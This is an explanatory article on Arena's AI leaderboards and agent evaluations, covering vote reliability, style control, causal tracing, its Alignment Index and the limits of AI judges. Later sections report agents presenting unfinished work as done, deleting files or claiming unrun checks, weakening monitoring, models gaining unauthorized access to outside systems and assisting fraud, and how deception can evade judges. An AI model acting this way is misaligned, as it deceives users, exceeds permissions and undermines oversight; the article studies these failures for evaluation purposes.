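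Fresh votes then dilute the advantage, which halves once a model has as many votes after release as it had in testing and falls to a tenth once it has nine times as many. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. It also promised to mark retired models and to state that every developer may test several variants, as capacity allows. It did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the ones that scored poorly.

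Unlike a gain from luck, a gain from tuning a model to voters' preferences does not fade. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment was not evidence about the live leaderboard. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its own votes, together with explicit scoring rubrics, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The images may simply have become better, but anyone who holds enough votes can evidently train a model towards a higher rank, so unequal access to the data matters.

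The two sides' figures on access are similar. Arena put open models' share at 40.9% and accused the critics of leaving out open-weight models, but the paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. That is a reasonable way to run a free service, but it gives the leading laboratories more data.

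### Whether votes track value

A quotation in Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, published when the company raised money in January 2026, sums up the second claim: "We cannot deploy AI responsibly without knowing how it delivers value to humans." Votes are evidence of that value only if voters can recognise a good answer.

Chiang and colleagues tested this by asking Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a sample of battles blind, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. They also favoured the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, more than the voters did, giving it 82% to 89% of wins compared with the voters' 76% to 81%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Careless voting of this kind shrinks the gaps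 between models without changing their order, but a shared taste for flattery, long answers or confident mistakes can change it. The comparison also used models of very different strength, and today's leaders are much harder to tell apart.

Critics think such tastes dominate. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. In early 2026 Surge AI accused voters of skimming for two seconds and rewarding length, bold headings and emojis. Its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they examined. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

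Surge sells human labelling to AI developers, and Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes with such companies "for the same dollar", according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The 52% is also hard to interpret. Leaving ties aside, votes cast by coin flip would differ from any reviewer's choices about half the time, so if the sample were representative, votes would contain no information about quality as Surge judges it. The students' results make that unlikely as a general rule, though it could be true of close battles between strong models.

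Arena's first remedy was style control. It adds measurable features of the two answers, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \beta\,(z_i - z_j).$$

Here θ is a model's score before conversion to Arena's scale, z measures the style of its answer, and β is how much style influences voters, estimated from all battles at once. If long answers win more often regardless of which model writes them, β accounts for that advantage, so it no longer raises the models' scores. When Arena introduced the method in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. However, the adjustment cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, and it does not correct for errors in short, plain answers.

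The factuality leaderboard, which Arena launched in July 2026, includes factual accuracy in models' scores. For a random sample of battles, software splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins a second, factual battle, by a margin that grows with the gap between the averages. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. Arena computes the final scores from both users' votes and the factual battles, giving the factual battles a default weight of 25%.

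Arena checked more than 2 million claims and rated 87% of those in ordinary chats as true. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factual accuracy increased. OpenAI's GPT and the Grok models rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. This supports the critics on one important point, that votes are a poor guide to which models are factually accurate.

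The correction is optional, and the default leaderboard doesn't include it. Averaging has a weakness too, because an answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous error scores about 90%. Replacing the voters with AI judges would introduce another bias, since Arena found in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

### One ranking for everybody

The gap between two models can vary widely with what people ask, and a single score per model doesn't capture that variation. In Chiang and colleagues' own data, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20 points on Arena's scale. Each sample had only 30 prompts, but the difference is too large to be chance. An overall score therefore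 depends on the mix of prompts that Arena's users happen to send.

The top place can also depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most, then refitted the scores without them. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets are unusually influential because a vote's influence on the fit is proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. When the favourite has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times the influence a win would have.

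Nobody removes votes this way in practice, and the search looks for the worst case. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Basketball rankings were similarly fragile: removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change first place. MT-bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Rank spreads help by showing near-ties, but Huang and colleagues found that deleting a few votes could also leave rankings based on confidence intervals without a sole leader. Deliberate manipulation is another risk. Researchers have shown that a few hundred false votes can shift the top places, though logins, rate limits and screening for suspicious voters make this harder.

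Angelopoulos responds to the differences between tasks by producing more rankings. Arena has separate leaderboards for areas such as web development, search and images, and its founders discussed "a leaderboard for each prompt" in an interview, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) develops this idea. It estimates Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt, averages the resulting win rates over the prompts that a person or business sends, and fits a new ranking to the averages.

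Suppose model A leads model B by 200 points on code, winning 76% of votes, and trails by 100 on poetry, winning 36%. For a user who asks for code and poetry equally often, A wins 56% of votes overall and leads by about 40 points. For a user who asks for poetry nine times out of ten and code otherwise, A wins 40% and trails by about 70, so the correct ranking depends on what the user asks for. Hardly any prompt receives enough votes to produce a ranking, so the method has to generalise from other prompts, and its scores for an unusual request are predictions more than measurements.

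### A referee paid by the players

According to the Latent Space hosts' summary, Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard a charity. Developers cannot pay to be listed or removed, and the scores come from real votes.

The same company sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It launched this service in September 2025, and Pulse 2.0 lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of the company's evaluations. The Next Web reported that annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied laboratory can cut its spending quickly. Investors put $150 million into the company in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October they added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series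 B* (2026).

None of this shows that anyone has bought a rank, and obvious favouritism would damage the reputation that makes the paid service worth buying. A subtler risk is that detailed analytics about Arena users' preferences would help a paying laboratory tune its models to those preferences and so raise its public score without any change to the rules. Arena also decides how often to show each model and how many private variants to accept, and these decisions affect its largest customers.

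LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* presents openness as the safeguard, on the grounds that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the released code and data. Outsiders can recompute scores from the released votes, but those votes don't show which private variants a developer withdrew. Singh and colleagues had to scrape battles from the site to count those variants.

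## Measuring agents in use, and his view of alignment

In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 letter to Arena's users, Angelopoulos wrote that their votes were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared taking part in Arena to taking part in a democracy. Arena's *Careers* page makes the more general claim that aligning AI with "human value" requires measuring its impact on people in the real world.

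"Aligned" could mean at least three things here. The AI could satisfy its user, obey its user's instructions, or act well towards everyone it affects. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to advertise a flat and stick to the facts. If the agent invents a glowing quote from a former tenant and the landlord never notices, the landlord is satisfied but the agent has disobeyed. If the landlord asked for the fake quote, the agent has obeyed, but whoever rents the flat because of it is worse off. A thumbs-up from the landlord would look the same in both cases. The comparison with democracy has a similar problem, because the future tenant is affected but has no vote.

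Angelopoulos's examples are mostly about users and businesses. In Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, an interview recorded shortly before Arena released its agent leaderboard, he said that a model meant to help Amazon sell more should be optimised for dollars. Such a model may serve shoppers well, but sales figures can't show whether it does, because misleading recommendations can also raise sales. He also acknowledged that people dislike refusals, which affects the rankings. Arena requires a minimum level of safety, and he regards anything stricter as a value judgment for the user to make. He has considered giving models ratings like those for films and ranking them within each class. This would suit adult content, but it would not protect a third party from a user who picked the most permissive class.

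The case for measuring AI after release is the same whichever meaning of alignment one uses. Angelopoulos said that a well-known company's model may still return an empty file when asked to build a website, and that laboratories come to Arena to find such failures. It is harder to determine whether Arena's measurements capture more than user satisfaction.

### How causal tracing works

Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that evaluating agents would require a different statistical model from the one used for Arena's votes. Arena's Bradley–Terry model suits a choice between two answers, but an agent works through a chain of steps, sometimes with several models, and a complaint at the end doesn't show which step caused it.

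Arena launched its replacement, causal tracing, in June 2026. The platform assigns models to agent sessions at random and compares the outcomes, as in a clinical trial. The same approach could randomise the tools, the instructions or other parts of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and so estimate the contribution of each. At launch Arena varied only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. It measured five outcomes:

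- Confirmed success, taken from the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
- Praise versus complaint, which counts as a success if the user's messages contain more praise.
- Steerability, meaning that when the user corrects the agent, the user then accepts the fix.
- Bash recovery, the number of further commands the agent needs to get going again after one of its own commands fails, with a penalty for giving up.
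- Tool hallucination, which counts as a failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist.

A model's treatment effect is the average outcome if every session used that model, minus the average under a baseline, normally an equal mix of all the models. Nobody can observe the same session with two different models. But random assignment makes the sessions that received a given model comparable, on average, with the rest, so their outcomes can be used to estimate how the other sessions would have turned out with that model.

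The platform does not have to pick every model equally often, so the estimator uses weights. When only the model varies, one can write it as

$$\hat\tau_m = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=m} Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=m} 1/p_i} - \frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i b_i/p_i}.$$

Here Y is the outcome of session i, A is the model it received, p is the probability that the platform picked that model, and b is that model's share of the baseline. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions makes the estimator "self-normalised" and keeps an estimated success rate between 0 and 100%.

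Suppose model A succeeds in 80% of sessions, B in 70% and C in 60%, and the platform gives A half the sessions and the others a quarter each. The raw average is 72.5%, but an equal mix would average 70%. Weighting each of A's sessions by 2/3 and the others by 4/3 recovers this 70% baseline, so A's effect, its success rate minus the baseline, is +10 points. If a fourth model with a 90% success rate joins, the baseline rises to 75% and A's effect falls to +5, although A has not changed. The gaps between models stay the same, so those gaps are safer to compare over time.

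Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, estimates each signal separately and then averages the signals. Its 95% confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, and Arena has plenty of data. In one week around the launch, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls.

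On 18 November 2026 Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, which it said gave clearer scores. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) followed four days later and covered more than a million sessions and 69 models, counting each effort setting separately. It combined task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, those two and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were within 12 points, with Sonnet first, so Fable's lead came largely from the other signals. A typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.60 with Opus.

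### Whose sessions, and whose feedback

Randomisation keeps a model from looking good just because people gave it easier work, which is an advantage over most studies of agents in use. But the comparison covers only people who use Arena's Agent Mode, the tasks they bring and the tools Arena supplies. In September 2026 Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. Arena's cost figures may therefore not apply to a company with its own harness. The company can weight Arena's results by its own mix of tasks, but only if its tasks of each type, such as coding, resemble those of Arena's users.

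Feedback is a problem even among Arena's users, because it is optional. If two models each succeed on 700 of 1,000 tasks and 20% of satisfied users click "approve", each model gets 140 approvals. If 20% of the first model's dissatisfied users click "disapprove", it gets 60 disapprovals and a measured success rate of 70%. If the second model's failures take longer to notice and only 10% of its dissatisfied users click, it gets 30 disapprovals and a measured rate of 82%.

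Random assignment can't correct this, because users decide whether to click after the model has done its work. Publishing each model's response rate (20% for the first model and 17% for the second) would help expose the problem, and following up with a random sample of users who didn't respond would help more. Steerability has a related weakness, because it counts only tasks on which the user corrected the agent. A model that errs only on the hardest tasks is therefore judged on the hardest corrections.

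Arena also found that agents occasionally present partly finished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff may well click "approve", which gives the agent credit for deceiving them.

### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. To find misconduct that users may have missed, an AI judge applies written rubrics, with human review, for three kinds of failure: unauthorized action (doing something the user has not permitted), false attribution (crediting something to the wrong source), and deceptive completion (presenting unfinished work as finished).

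GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. After the November changes, Arena still listed alignment as a separate leaderboard, and the Coding Index does not include it, so somebody choosing an agent by its coding score would have to look up its conduct separately.

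The index mainly measures whether agents respect their users' limits and tell them the truth. It covers more than user satisfaction, because a judge with access to the session record can catch a false claim that pleased the user.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an independent study, used AI judges to estimate how common similar failures are in 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own coding agents. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done or concealing an ongoing error. In 1.9%, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. These rates are not directly comparable with the index, because the study covers only coding and its categories only partly match Arena's. The results also don't support a reliable ranking of models, because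 each model ran on a different, non-random subset of the data.

Arena's sample is large enough to measure failures this common. If the sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A true rate of 1.8% would then produce about 60 cases, with a margin of about ±0.45 percentage points. Two models whose rates differed by one percentage point would be easy to tell apart if the judge made no mistakes.

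### Errors by the AI judge

A week before the index, Arena published its finding that AI judges prefer their own answers. A 70% increase means, for example, that if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose its own answers in 68% when acting as judge.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that strong models favour their own answers because those answers are better. Human voters make mistakes, so disagreeing with them does not prove bias. But if two models judge the same comparison between their answers and each picks its own, they can't both be right. When judges from many developers all favour their own answers, at least some of that must be error.

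The 70% figure does not apply to the Alignment Index, whose judge checks sessions against a rubric instead of choosing between two answers. A milder version of this bias could still change the ranking. Suppose two models both misbehave in 2% of sessions. The judge catches 80% of the first model's violations and wrongly flags 2% of its clean sessions, so it reports a rate of 3.6%. The judge is more lenient with the second model, which comes from the same developer as the judge. It catches 60% of that model's violations and wrongly flags 1% of its clean sessions, so it reports a rate of 2.2%.

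If people review every flagged session and throw out the false alarms, the rates become 1.6% and 1.2%. Both are too low, and the second model still looks better, because nobody has looked for the violations that the judge missed. Reviewing only the flagged sessions therefore doesn't remove the AI judge's bias. The reviewers also have to read a random sample of each model's sessions that the judge passed.

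Prediction-powered inference makes that correction, but rare failures are difficult for it to handle. In this example, 500 randomly chosen sessions that the judge passed would contain about two missed violations for the first model and four for the second. Chance could easily reverse that order. Reviewers would need thousands of human-checked sessions per model, or a way to find the sessions where the judge is most likely to have made a mistake.

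### Rare failures and harm to other people

Even a perfect judge would have trouble with the worst failures, which are also likely to be the rarest. If a model has no violations in 3,300 sessions, the highest true rate p that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^{3300} = 0.05,$$

which gives p of about 0.09%. That sounds small, but the June post described 128,244 agent sessions, and at that rate about 115 of them would contain the failure.

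Some serious incidents are much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. At that frequency, a sample of 3,300 sessions would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one, and ordinary users rarely ask for anything like these tests.

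The fourth case was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Finding such cases therefore depended on which transcripts the judge was given as well as on the judge's quality.

In those tests, the people giving the instructions wanted the models to break into systems, and the victims were outsiders. A rubric that checks whether an agent exceeds its user's permission could pass this conduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes case studies of frontier models assisting fraud, which such a rubric could also pass. An agent that helps a user commit fraud on request and accurately reports what it did has neither acted without permission nor misled the user, but it has failed badly by the broadest meaning of alignment.

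Deception can also leave no evidence for a judge to find. A judge can easily catch an agent that claims to have run a test when the log contains none. But if the agent runs the test, understands that the result is bad and calls it inconclusive, the log may look the same as if it had honestly misread the result. Better tools will catch some of these cases. In November 2026 Arena reported that it could evaluate applications better by having computer-use agents operate them. Such a judge can discover that a button does nothing, whatever the agent being evaluated claimed, but it can't determine whether that agent knew the button didn't work.

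### His views on risk, work and open models

When Angelopoulos talks about risk, he mostly means unreliability. He told Frontier Systems that nobody yet knows how to deploy AI reliably and that what is missing is measurement after release. When asked to define intelligence, he said he does not think much about artificial general intelligence and is more interested in outcomes, such as a more efficient process or more years of healthy life. He did not discuss catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI in that interview. His company's work is relevant to both, but he has said little about them in public.

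His main prediction was that long-running agents will become "the central unit of work", with people removed from much of the process. He concluded that an agent's reliability matters more if nobody is watching it, and that the right way to evaluate such an agent is "unknown, never been built". The admission is notable because causal tracing depends heavily on users' reactions, and an agent that works alone for days produces few of them. He also expects autonomous AI scientists to change how research works. He gave no forecast of how many jobs agents might replace.

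By August his interviews had moved further into policy. 20VC's *Arena CEO* (2026) lists among its topics whether a government, a neutral body or nobody should decide if a model is safe to release, whether the United States will ban Chinese models, and whether running such a model on one's own computers removes the risk of a hidden backdoor. These are the programme's questions and don't reveal his answers. Some chapter titles read more like positions, including "We Need Guardian Models: AI Watching Over AI" and a call for the United States to build a great open-source model. But titles are weak evidence of his policy views, and none of these is a proposal for regulation. Guardian models, if he does favour them, would face the problems with AI judges that Arena has documented.

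He has been more direct about the market. According to a Business Insider summary that Arena reproduces, he said that companies are "terrified" of working with either the frontier laboratories or open models from China. According to the description of his interview on the podcast Grit, he explains why there may never be one dominant model. He told Frontier Systems that developers were settling into niches, such as coding for Anthropic and consumers for OpenAI, while the largest laboratories were also trying to build one model that handles every kind of input and output. He wants many developers to thrive, and openly acknowledged that Arena has a stake in this, since its business would lose value if there were few developers left to compare.
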